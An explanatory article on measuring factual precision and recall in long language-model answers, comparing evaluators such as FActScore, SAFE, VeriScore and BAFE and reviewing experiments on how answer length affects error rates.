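# Factual precision and response length in long-form language model answers

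## What factual precision means and how it relates to length

Factual precision is the share of factual claims in a text that are supported by a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. Researchers use it to grade the longer answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that writes a biography or explains a disease usually gets some details right and others wrong, in the same fluent tone. Whether it gets a larger share of them wrong when it writes more is partly a question of measurement, because "more errors" can refer to several quantities that do not always rise or fall together.

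### Claims as the unit of counting

The answer to a simple question, such as the year of the first Moon landing, can be marked right or wrong, but a 150-word biography makes too many claims for a single verdict. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies by three commercial systems against Wikipedia, and counted between 26 and 41 pieces of information in the average answer. Even single sentences are too large to mark this way, since ChatGPT's averaged 4.4 pieces of information and 40% of its sentences mixed true and false ones. A rule that fails any text containing an error gives the same zero to a text that is two-thirds right and one that is a tenth right. A "partly supported" label helps little, because checkers disagree about when it applies.

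Min and colleagues therefore count atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. (They and many others say "atomic fact", although an atomic fact in this sense may be false.) One of their worked examples is a sentence that introduces Michael Collins as a retired American astronaut and test pilot, with his date of birth and his post on Apollo 11. It yields eight claims:

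- He was born on 31 October 1930.
- He is retired.
- He is American.
- He was an astronaut.
- He was a test pilot.
- He was a Command Module Pilot.
- He held that post on Apollo 11.
- He held it on Apollo 11 in 1969.

The last three claims overlap. One of the eight claims would be false if the sentence had dated the mission to 1970, but three would be false if Collins had never been a Command Module Pilot. How much a mistake lowers precision therefore depends partly on how the splitter divides the sentence, and splitters differ. Min and colleagues had a language model split the text first, and their human experts then split its claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

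A claim is supported if the chosen source confirms it, which is not quite the same as being true. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three of them elsewhere on the web. The choice of source can have a much larger effect than this. For biographies of the same 183 people, Min and colleagues' human checkers, who could search English Wikipedia, measured the 2023 ChatGPT's precision at 58.3%. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports 13.3% for the newer GPT-4o-mini, counting claims as supported only if the evidence retrieved for each prompt confirmed them. The newer model is unlikely to be four times worse at biographies, so the narrower evidence probably explains most of the gap. A precision figure means little without its source, and figures from different papers are seldom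 comparable.

### Precision, detail and recall

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, write T for the number of claims in an answer and S for the number of supported ones. Factual precision is then S/T. S by itself is the detail level, which is distinct from length in words because a long answer can consist largely of filler. The error count is T − S, the number of unsupported claims. Two invented answers to the same question show how these come apart:

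| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims (T) | 20 | 100 |
| Supported claims, or detail level (S) | 19 | 85 |
| Error count (T − S) | 1 | 15 |
| Factual precision (S/T) | 95% | 85% |

Real models differ in the same way. Min and colleagues estimated a precision of about 40% for the 7-billion-parameter versions of both Alpaca and Vicuna, two openly released models. But Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's 46, so Alpaca made roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims per biography, against 18 and 27 for Vicuna, a difference that precision alone doesn't show.

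Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer ought to contain that it does contain. Min and colleagues give the example of a short life of Mary I of England that is accurate nearly throughout. It tells how she lost her place in the succession and leaves out how she regained it and became queen. Precision cannot register the omission, because the missing fact is not among the claims in the answer. To measure recall somebody has to draw up a list of what belongs there. Jafari and colleagues do this by retrieving documents on the subject, extracting facts from them, and having a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its importance to the topic. Recall is then the share of listed facts that the answer covers, with or without extra weight for the important ones. (A cheaper approach, behind the score known as F1@K, replaces the list with a target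 number of supported claims, K.)

Recall depends heavily on which facts are on the list. If the list for answers A and B has 100 facts, including every supported claim in either answer, recall is 19% for A and 85% for B. Now suppose the reader wanted only 20 main facts, and both answers cover the same 19 of them. Recall is then 95% for both, and B's other 66 supported claims don't raise its recall.

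Making more claims does not always raise recall much. On a set of general-knowledge prompts, Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made over 50% more claims than GPT-4o-mini. Its recall was only 1.8 points higher (44.4% against 42.6%), and its precision was 10 points lower (28.6% against 38.6%). These are two different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

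Marginal precision is the precision of only the claims that a longer answer adds. If answer B contains all of answer A, then B adds 80 claims, of which 85 − 19 = 66 are supported, so its marginal precision is 66/80, or 82.5%. B's overall precision is the average of the precision of the old and new claims, weighted by their numbers: 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 82.5% = 85%. Lengthening an answer therefore lowers its precision exactly when the marginal precision is below the precision it already had. The overall figure understates the drop because it still includes the accurate opening claims. For a reader who already has A and is deciding whether to ask for more, the marginal precision is the relevant figure.

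The calculation requires B to contain A, and real answers rarely meet that condition. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes two GPT-4o biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. The 100-word version dates his term as Chief Justice of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. The 200-word version wrongly puts his appointment in 2009. Because the longer text changes a claim as well as adding new ones, subtracting one set of totals from the other no longer gives the precision of any actual group of claims. The researcher has to identify the new claims and check those.

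### Three questions about errors

The claim that longer answers have more errors can mean that the number of errors rises with length, that the share of claims that are wrong rises, or that the chance of a wholly correct answer falls. The first and third follow from length alone, because a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong.

Suppose that every claim in an answer has the same chance e of being wrong. An answer with T claims then contains e × T errors on average. If e is above zero, this number grows with T, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that the answer contains no errors is (1 − e)^T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

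With an error rate of 5%, an answer of 20 claims has one error on average and a 36% chance of having none. An answer of 100 claims has five errors on average and a 0.6% chance of having none. Even with an error rate of 1%, the chance of having no errors falls from 82% at 20 claims to 37% at 100. Longer answers therefore contain more errors on average and are less likely to be error-free, even if the model is as reliable on its hundredth claim as on its first.

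The formula for the chance of a clean answer is approximate because errors may cluster. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports a small test of AI tools on questions about a set of documents, in which 12 of 40 answers contained a hallucination, meaning a statement without foundation, and the hallucinations tended to cluster. Clustering leaves more answers clean than the formula predicts for the same error rate. In the extreme case, where each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of a clean answer is 1 − e at every length. Even with clustering, adding a claim never raises the chance of a clean answer, because it cannot repair an earlier mistake, and it lowers that chance whenever the new claim might be the only wrong one.

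Only an experiment can show whether the share of errors rises or falls as answers get longer. A model might run out of claims it can make reliably and add less reliable ones, which would lower precision. Or it might add safe statements, such as that a programme it has just named is a television show, which would raise precision. Earlier studies had disagreed. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

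Answer B has 14 more errors than answer A because of both effects. At A's error rate of 5%, B's 80 additional claims would have added 4 errors through length alone. The other 10 come from the higher error rate among those claims.

### What a missing fact and a false one cost

Whether A or B is the better answer depends on how much a missing fact harms the reader compared with a false claim. Let v be the harm from each missing fact and c the harm from each false claim. Moving from A to B adds 66 facts and 14 falsehoods, so B is better if 66v > 14c, which means a false claim is less than about 4.7 times as harmful as a missing fact. A journalist collecting leads, who will check each one anyway, loses a few minutes to a false claim and should prefer B. Someone who intends to publish the text unchecked may well consider a false claim more than 5 times as harmful as a missing fact, and should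 prefer A. More generally, added claims with a marginal precision of m are worth having as long as c/v is below m/(1 − m). This limit is 19 at a marginal precision of 95% and 1 at 50%.

This sum simplifies by treating all facts as equally valuable and all falsehoods as equally harmful. A wrong date of birth and a wrong criminal conviction each count as one false claim, though the second is usually more harmful. For some uses, adding up the harms doesn't work because a single error makes the whole document unusable. The probability that an answer is entirely correct is a better measure in those cases.

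Precision used alone implies an extreme ratio. It ranks A above B however much the missing facts are worth, and it gives full marks to an answer that makes one safe claim and stops. Min and colleagues acknowledge this about their own measure and recommend reporting it with the number of claims and the rate of abstention, which is how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that "errors are worse than abstentions". That statement does not specify how much worse, and the choice between A and B depends on whether the ratio is above or below 4.7.

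### Preference tuning

Developers also shape this trade-off, often without stating any ratio, when they use preference tuning to train a model towards answers people prefer. They usually start with a model that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. In the standard formula, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the probability that people prefer B to A is 1/(1 + exp(r_A − r_B)), so only the difference between the scores matters. If raters choose B over A three times in four, the reward model should learn to score B about 1.1 higher. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. (Some methods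 skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as a "proxy signal", used because nobody can write an exact formula for what people want. Amatya and colleagues point out that standard preference tuning does not focus on factuality, and nothing in the procedure requires anyone to check claims against a source. A rater can easily see that B is fuller than A, but finding B's 15 unsupported claims takes much more work. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have a single biography checked, and those biographies had fewer than half as many claims as B.

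## How evaluators score the facts in a long answer

Human checking costs $4 a biography, which is too much for anyone who wants to compare many models or answer lengths. Most figures for factual precision therefore come from an evaluator, a program that uses one language model to check the claims of another. Evaluators differ in which claims they count, where they look for evidence and whether they give credit for completeness. Each of these choices can change how precision appears to vary with length.

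### FActScore

Many later evaluators are variations on FActScore, which Min and colleagues ran first with human checkers and then as software. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the software with openly available models and describe how the original works:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into atomic claims.
2. For each claim, a search program finds the five Wikipedia passages that best match the subject's name and the claim.
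3. A language model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". Its reply settles whether the claim counts as supported.
4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

The score of a whole model is an average over its answers. Let M be the model, M_x its answer to prompt x, and A_y the list of claims in an answer y. Then

f(y) = (number of claims in A_y that the source supports) / |A_y|

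FActScore(M) = E[f(M_x) | M_x responds]

Here |A_y| is the number of claims (T in the previous section), and E is the average over prompts. The condition after the bar excludes prompts the model declined to answer, so refusals don't lower a cautious model's score. The 2023 ChatGPT scored 58.3% on the biographies it wrote, but it declined 14.2% of the requests, and counting each refusal as zero would lower its score to 50.0%.

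FActScore gives every answer the same weight in its average, whatever the answer's length. Answers A and B from the previous section have precisions of 95% and 85%, so a model that wrote only these two would score 90%, although 104 of its 120 claims, or 87%, are supported. If a model's longest answers are its least accurate, FActScore understates the share of its claims that are false.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula. There must be no debate about whether the source supports a claim, every claim must matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions reasonably well, though not perfectly. For example, they found a Wikipedia table for the film *Kick* that listed one award for a debut director, while the text mentioned several.

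Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, drop the assumption that sources agree. Their evaluator gives each claim a starting probability of 50% and each retrieved passage a high one, such as 99%. It then calculates how likely each claim is from which passages support or contradict the claim and each other. In their example, one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it somewhat more strongly, so the claim's probability falls to 32%. When they add a third passage that contradicts the second, the probability rises to 59% and the claim counts as supported.

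The human checkers also labeled claims irrelevant if they were off the subject or depended on an earlier, unsupported claim. Min and colleagues' totals show that these claims stayed in the denominator, so a false claim could lower an answer's human score further through the claims that depended on it. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the total was supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant (the rest were refusals), and 50.0/(50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3) gives the published 58.3%. Without the irrelevant claims, the figure would be 64.5%.

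The formula ignores recall, as Min and colleagues warn, but their software penalises very short answers. In the copy of the code on uithub (2023), the program multiplies the score of any answer with n ≤ 10 claims by exp(1 − 10/n). If every claim is supported, an answer with eight claims therefore scores 78% instead of 100%, one with five scores 37%, and one with two scores less than 2%.

Min and colleagues explain in the software's instructions that ten claims correspond to about two sentences, and that the penalty usually leaves the ranking of systems unchanged. Users can switch the penalty off, and the program also reports the score without it. Answers A and B are too long to be affected. But on the default settings, paragraphs would score higher than one-sentence answers even if the share of true claims were the same. The software also doesn't check for refusals by default, so the splitter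 can process a refusal as if it were a very short biography.

### Which claims to count and where to look

FActScore's software can count a true statement as an error when the subject's own Wikipedia page doesn't support it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this, but Flaherty's page does not. The splitter can also produce the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to.

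In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues addressed both problems with an evaluator named SAFE. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, and drops claims that it judges irrelevant to the question. By default it then runs five Google searches for each remaining claim before it reaches a verdict. This widens the evidence a great deal, but Zhao and colleagues and Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, both report that the relevance check also throws out claims it should have kept. (Both teams were proposing competitors to SAFE.)

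Song and colleagues were more concerned with which claims are counted. FActScore and SAFE are designed to turn everything in a text into claims, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. SAFE extracted the claim "3.2 is a number" from one text. From a single phrase about Longwood House, it produced four claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the phrase is accurate, the answer gets credit four times for one piece of information.

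VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, defined as descriptions of a single event or state together with the details needed to identify it. The extractor receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "the film" with a title without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and checks it against up to ten results. Three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's on texts from eight sources, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. The number of claims it finds varies sensibly with the kind of text, with about two per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

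A narrower definition of a claim changes what precision measures in a long answer. If a model pads its answer with encouragement or analogies, VeriScore excludes the padding, while FActScore may count it as unsupported. The two could therefore give different results on whether a longer answer is less precise, even if they rated every factual statement in it the same way.

BAFE, which Zhao and colleagues built for their experiments on answer length, keeps FActScore's Wikipedia check and adds a second one. If the retrieved page does not support a claim, a language model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own and issues one Google query, and the evaluator compares the claim with the top five results. Only claims that fail both checks count as errors. Most of the saving over SAFE comes from sending fewer claims to the search engine and using one query for each instead of five. BAFE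 has no relevance filter because Zhao and colleagues saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined.

BAFE applies the second check only to claims that the first one rejected, so it can correct the rejection of a true claim but not the acceptance of a false one. BAFE is therefore better protected against undercounting true claims than against overcounting them.

### Agreement with human checkers

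Zhao and colleagues tested the three evaluators on 786 claims from 18 biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. Three university students, who could use the whole internet, labelled every claim, and each claim received the majority label.

| Evaluator | Evidence | Agreement with the majority | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
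| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

FActScore differed from the majority on 236 claims, SAFE on 122 and BAFE on 84. BAFE did better with one search than SAFE did with five, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to search snippets being short and often repeating each other. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because none of the snippets mentioned his stage work, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page describe it. It also rejected the correct claim that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations, after its searches repeatedly returned a line about the film's 50 nominations for awards of all kinds.

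FActScore's poor result partly reflects a disagreement about what should count as support, since the students could accept a claim on any reliable evidence, while FActScore is meant to measure support in Wikipedia. The students did not always agree with each other. They were unanimous on 685 claims, so the average student sided with the majority about 96% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each student's own vote counted toward the majority. BAFE's 89% is good but clearly lower than a person's score. The sample of 18 biographies is also small, because claims from the same biography tend to be similarly easy or hard to check. The 38 claims that separate BAFE from SAFE are therefore modest evidence that BAFE is more accurate, though the difference in cost is clear.

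Min and colleagues report a much better result for the software version of FActScore in its original paper, with an error rate below 2%. That figure compares a system's average score from the software with its average from human checkers, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. It also uses the best version of the evaluator for each system. As an evaluator, ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model combined with a second statistical test, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported claims. It gave biographies that ChatGPT had written a score of 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from human checkers. The smaller model erred in both directions, and its estimate was 58.7%. For biographies by PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine, the smaller model's estimate was almost 10 points too low.

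Changing the evaluator can change a score by more than most differences that researchers study. For GPT-4's biographies, the two versions of the evaluator that Min and colleagues recommend give scores of 73.1% and 59.9%, and Lage and Ostermann's evaluator gives 50.1%. Across models, however, the three sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.99. An evaluator that is too strict or too lenient can still rank models in roughly the right order if it is equally strict with all of them.

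### Evaluator error that looks like a length effect

A comparison between short and long answers likewise requires the evaluator to be equally strict at every length. There is good reason to doubt that it is, because longer answers often include facts that are harder to check. A biography usually opens with the subject's nationality, profession and birth, which will be on the subject's own page. A longer one goes on to minor roles, colleagues and employers, and the evidence for these may be on another page or not online at all. The Taylor Hackford claim is an example. Human checkers can miss such evidence too. Min and colleagues describe one who rejected a true claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, because the fact was on the newspaper's page and not on Arbore's.

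Let p be the true share of correct claims. Let s be the chance that the evaluator accepts a correct claim, and f the chance that it accepts a false one. The precision it reports is then

reported precision = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose that 95% of a model's claims are correct at any answer length, and that the evaluator accepts 10% of false claims. It accepts 98% of the correct claims among the first 20, but only 88% of those among the next 80, because these are more obscure. A 20-claim answer then scores 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 93.6%. The next 80 claims score 84.1%, which brings the 100-claim answer to 86.0%. Measured precision falls by more than 7 points, although the model's actual precision stays at 95%.

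"Unsupported" often means only that the evaluator found no evidence. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% and contradicted under 3%. The results were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, which VeriScore counts as unsupported. Some of these claims were false, and others were true but too vague or obscure for the search to confirm.

Evaluator error can also hide a real decline. The formula rearranges to f + (s − f) × p, so when s and f stay constant, any change in true precision is multiplied by s − f. An evaluator that accepts 95% of correct claims and 30% of false ones would report a real fall of 10 points as 6.5. This can happen even if the evaluator is equally accurate at every length, whereas a false decline appears only if its accuracy changes with length.

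BAFE's second check removes much of the problem with single Wikipedia pages, which is a good reason to prefer it to FActScore for experiments on length, but the problem could still affect results. With BAFE, GPT-4o's precision on biographies fell by 4 points between about 100 and 500 words, while BAFE's labels differed from the students' on nearly 11% of claims. If that disagreement were the same at all lengths, it could not have caused the fall. But if about 95% of the claims were correct at both lengths, the whole fall could come from a rise of a little over 4 points in the share of correct claims that BAFE marks as wrong. Comparing agreement on early and late claims would test this directly, but Zhao and colleagues report agreement only for all 786 claims together.

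### F1@K and the choice of K

F1@K, which Marinescu and colleagues credit to the team behind SAFE, combines precision with recall measured against the target number K. Recall is the number of supported claims as a share of K, up to a maximum of 1:

P = S/T

R_K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

If S is zero, the score is zero. The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low when either is low. VeriScore is the average of F1@K over a model's answers to a set of prompts.

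Answer A has 19 supported claims out of 20, and answer B has 85 out of 100. K alone determines which one wins:

| | Precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 | Recall at K = 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Answer B | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

A still leads at K = 21, by 0.93 to 0.92, but trails at K = 22, by 0.90 to 0.92. As K rises further, A's score keeps falling, while B's stays at 0.92 until K passes 85.

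The choice of K also affects how risky a claim can be and still raise the expected score. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and adding a claim raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For answer A at K = 64, half the score is 0.23, so even a claim that is three times as likely to be wrong as right would raise the score on average. In the terms of the previous section, this treats a false claim as less than a third as harmful as a missing fact. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall cannot rise, and another claim raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim in the answer. These incentives matter more when developers use such a score as a training reward.

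K is hard to choose. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they test, calculated separately for each kind of prompt. Marinescu and colleagues use 32 for biographies, 22 for history questions and 23 for continuations of passages from books. A median is at least a realistic target, but it describes what models write, not what a reader needs. Jafari and colleagues call the approach "brittle" because the right number of facts also depends on the question and on how much detail the user asked for.

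The median also depends on which models are tested. The twelve systems whose biographies Min and colleagues scored by software averaged from about 17 to 61 claims per biography, and the median of those averages was about 37. Someone who set K to 37 would rank B well above A, by 0.92 to 0.67. Someone who tested only the three versions of Alpaca, which averaged about 17 claims, would set K to about 17 and rank A first. K is therefore semi-arbitrary, and F1@K scores from studies that use different values of K do not measure the same thing.

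A second weakness of F1@K, whatever the value of K, is that every supported claim counts towards recall, even if no reader would want to know it. A biography could reach K by listing the subject's minor awards and never mention what made the person famous. If the extractor produces claims like "Longwood House is a place", an answer could even get part of the way to K on statements that nobody would think to make. F1@K discourages short answers, but it measures how much true information an answer contains, which is closer to detail than to recall.

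### Recall against a list of important facts

Jafari and colleagues replace K with the list of rated facts described in the previous section, which they call a reference set. They used Wikipedia for 183 biographies and Google Search for 200 prompts from LongFact, a collection of general-knowledge questions. They also tested 200 prompts from LongForm, a dataset in which a language model wrote questions to fit existing web texts. A language model extracts facts from the documents one passage at a time, and a clustering step merges facts with nearly the same meaning.

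If r is a fact's rating for relevance to the question and s its rating for salience, or importance to the topic, both from 1 to 5, the weight of the fact is

importance = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two. Jafari and colleagues mostly set both to 1, so a fact with two top ratings has a weight of 2, and a fact with two bottom ratings has no weight at all. A language model then judges whether the answer states or clearly implies each fact. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of the set.

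On the earlier list of 100 facts, unweighted recall was 19% for answer A and 85% for answer B. Now suppose that the 20 main facts each have a weight of 2, and that the other 80 are rated 2 for both qualities, which gives each a weight of 0.5. Both answers cover 19 main facts, and B alone covers 66 of the others, so A scores 38/80, or 47.5%, and B scores 71/80, or 89%. B still gets credit for its additional detail, but the gap between the two scores is smaller.

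Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With all facts weighted equally, recall ranged from 3% to 11% on biographies, 4% to 9% on LongForm, and 30% to 44% on LongFact. They conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for every model on biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision.

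On LongForm, as on the general-knowledge prompts, Gemini gained little recall from its extra claims. It made about 3.1 claims for every fact in the reference set, while GPT-4o-mini made 1.4. Gemini's recall was 8.3%, compared with 7.2% for GPT-4o-mini, and its precision was 24.5%, compared with 33.4%. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest recall, 8.5%, with about 2.1 claims per fact. Counting supported claims without checking which facts they covered would have given Gemini far more credit for its length.

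Jafari and colleagues tested whether models cover the important facts first by comparing recall on the single top-ranked fact, the top five and the whole set. Models covered the few most important facts relatively well and the rest less reliably. Ranking by salience worked well for the single top fact, which suggests that models tend to begin with whatever is most prominent about a subject. Relevance to the question mattered more on the whole set. If this pattern is general, a short answer leaves out fewer important facts than unweighted recall or a high K would suggest.

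The very low recall on biographies is a reason for some caution about the reference sets. They contained 11.4 facts on average, so GPT-4o-mini's recall of 9.1% means that a typical biography covered about one of them, which is surprisingly poor for a biography with nearly 30 claims. Part of the reason may be that the model extracting the facts was instructed to find "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. Such a list could easily leave out the ordinary facts that a biography is expected to contain. Jafari and colleagues also note that missing or noisy documents can distort recall. A reference set is a better idea than a fixed K because it at least specifies which facts are missing, but the accuracy of its recall figures depends on the quality of the list.

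## What happens to precision when a model is asked for a longer answer

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether length lowers precision. They asked GPT-4o to write about the same subjects at five lengths, and kept the question and the evaluator (BAFE) the same. Comparisons between different models are much less informative. Asking for a short answer can also make a model less accurate on some questions.

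### GPT-4o at 100 to 500 words

In the experiment, GPT-4o wrote about the 183 people from the FActScore biographies, who range from famous to obscure, and about 140 subjects that are not people, such as the Hendra virus, from 26 topics including music and chemistry. The user's message was "Tell me a bio of" or "Tell me about", followed by the name. The system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's message, set the length at around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. GPT-4o always picked the most probable next word, so random variation in word choice could not affect the comparison.

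Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at about 200 and 90.5% at about 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The error rate grew by a similar proportion in both cases, although precision fell by 4.0 points on biographies and only 1.2 points on the other subjects. Errors rose from 5.5% to 9.5% on biographies, a factor of 1.7, and from 1.9% to 3.1% on the other subjects, a factor of 1.6. The second fall in precision is smaller mainly because GPT-4o made fewer errors about those subjects to begin with.

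### What the extra 400 words contain

A fall of 4 points sounds small, but the long answer is also five times as long. To calculate the effect on the number of errors, suppose that the number of claims per word is the same at every length, and that the long answer contains everything in the short one. If the 100-word biography has n claims, the 500-word biography has 5n. Then:

errors at 100 words = 0.055 × n

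errors at 500 words = 0.095 × 5n = 0.475 × n

ratio = 0.475/0.055 = 8.6

marginal precision = (0.905 × 5n − 0.945 × n)/(5n − n) = 3.58/4 = 89.5%

The long biography therefore has about 8.6 times as many errors as the short one, and about 10.5% of the claims in the additional 400 words are wrong.

| | Biographies | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at about 100 words | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| Precision at about 500 words | 90.5% | 96.9% |
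| Errors at 500 words, as a multiple of errors at 100 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Marginal precision of the added 400 words | 89.5% | 96.6% |

In the biographies that people checked for Min and colleagues, the three systems made about one claim for every four words. At that rate, a 100-word biography has 25 claims, of which 1.4 are wrong on average, and a 500-word biography has 125 claims, of which 11.9 are wrong. If the error rate had stayed at the short biography's 5.5%, the long one would have had 6.9 errors. So about half of the 10.5 additional errors come from length alone, and the rest come from the higher error rate.

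The 200-word result shows roughly where the decline happens. By the same method, the marginal precision is 89.9% for the second hundred words and 89.4% for the next three hundred, so the text after the first hundred words is about equally reliable throughout. If the first hundred words were 94.5% accurate and all later text were 89.5% accurate, precision at 200 words would be 92.0%, close to the 92.2% that Zhao and colleagues measured. Overall precision would then keep falling after 200 words only because the more accurate opening becomes a smaller part of the answer. These estimates are sensitive to small errors. If the true figure at 200 words were half a point lower, the marginal precision of the second hundred words would be 88.9%, and the decline would seem to stop even earlier. The experiment ended at 500 words, so it does not show whether precision would level off near 89.5% in answers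 of 2,000 words.

The first assumption, a constant number of claims per word, affects the ratio of errors more than the marginal precision. Longer answers may contain more filler. For instance, the 200-word biography of the judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru adds that he gained recognition for his expertise and earned the respect of his peers. If filler reduced the long answer to 4n claims, it would have 6.9 times as many errors as the short one instead of 8.6, but the marginal precision would still be 89.2%. Even with 2.5n claims, it would be 87.8%.

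Filler may also affect measured precision because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, BAFE assumes every statement can be checked. If BAFE counts "earned the respect of his peers" as a claim and finds no evidence for it, the answer's measured precision falls without a factual error.

The second assumption, that the long answer contains the short one, is false for Kakru's biography and probably for others. The 89.5% is therefore best read as the supported share of the net increase in claims when a user asks for 500 words instead of 100, or about 8.5 more supported claims for each additional unsupported one. By the rule from the first section, the longer biography is worth having for a reader who thinks a false claim is less than 8.5 times as harmful as a missing fact. For the other subjects, the limit is about 28 times.

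Chance is unlikely to explain the result on biographies. At one claim for every four words, the 183 biographies contain about 4,600 claims at the shortest length and 23,000 at the longest. Errors about the same person tend to occur together, so these samples are less informative than their size suggests, but a 4-point fall is still large for them. The 1.2-point fall on other subjects is less certain. BAFE would show this fall without any real decline in precision if it wrongly rejected 1.2% more of the correct claims in long answers than in short ones.

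A bigger limitation is that the length curves come from a single model, GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues chose it partly because it follows length instructions well, and they warn that parts of their design may not work with models that don't.

### Other tests of longer answers

Jerry Wei and colleagues ran an earlier length test on GPT-4-Turbo, described in an appendix to the 2024 work that introduced SAFE. Zhao and colleagues report that precision also declined over longer outputs in that test, although they consider the test unsystematic. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same developer, so similar results from the two models do not show that the effect is general.

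Zhao and colleagues mention a contrary result by Yiyang Zhou and colleagues, who found in 2024 that longer descriptions did not lead to more hallucinations in models that describe images. The two results can easily both be right, because a model describing a picture has the picture as its source, while GPT-4o had to produce its biographies from what it had learned in training.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a different kind of test, which requests the same facts in short and long answers. Each model is asked several questions one at a time and told to answer each in a single sentence. It is then asked for the same facts together in a longer query and told to give only the requested information. Most models answered 30% to 50% of the questions correctly in both formats, and almost all of them did better on the separate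 questions. In the long answers, accuracy fell by about 5% with each later position in the list of requests.

This is useful evidence because the long answer cannot be worse simply by including more obscure facts. But a query with several questions also requires the model to keep track of several requests, which a request for a 500-word biography does not. We therefore can't assume that the effect is the same size for the biographies.

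Many current systems retrieve documents and answer from them. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports an experiment on such systems, with 50 answers in each condition and GPT-5.1 as the judge of faithfulness, meaning how well an answer keeps to the documents. Longer answers tended to score lower. The correlation between length and faithfulness was −0.56 on SQuAD v2, a question set whose reference answers are short phrases from a passage. It was −0.26 on MuSiQue and −0.25 on HotpotQA, two other question sets, but with samples of this size these weaker correlations could be due to chance.

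Concise answers scored higher than verbose ones, but a statistical correction for length reversed the result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* attributes the original advantage to "the mechanical fact that shorter answers contain fewer claims to verify". This explanation is doubtful if faithfulness is measured as a share of claims, since making fewer claims does not by itself raise that share. The corrected scores are also relevant to few users, because a prompt for a verbose answer works largely by making the answer longer, and correcting for length removes much of that effect. The uncorrected scores, which favour the concise prompt, are more useful for choosing between the two.

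### Comparisons between models

If longer answers from one model are less precise, it is tempting to expect models that write more to be less precise than models that write less. The FActScore data from 2023 show no such pattern. Among the three systems whose biographies people checked, the opposite was true:

| System | Claims per biography | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5% |
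| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI had a search engine, and ChatGPT declined far more requests than InstructGPT. Both differences probably matter far more than a dozen additional claims.

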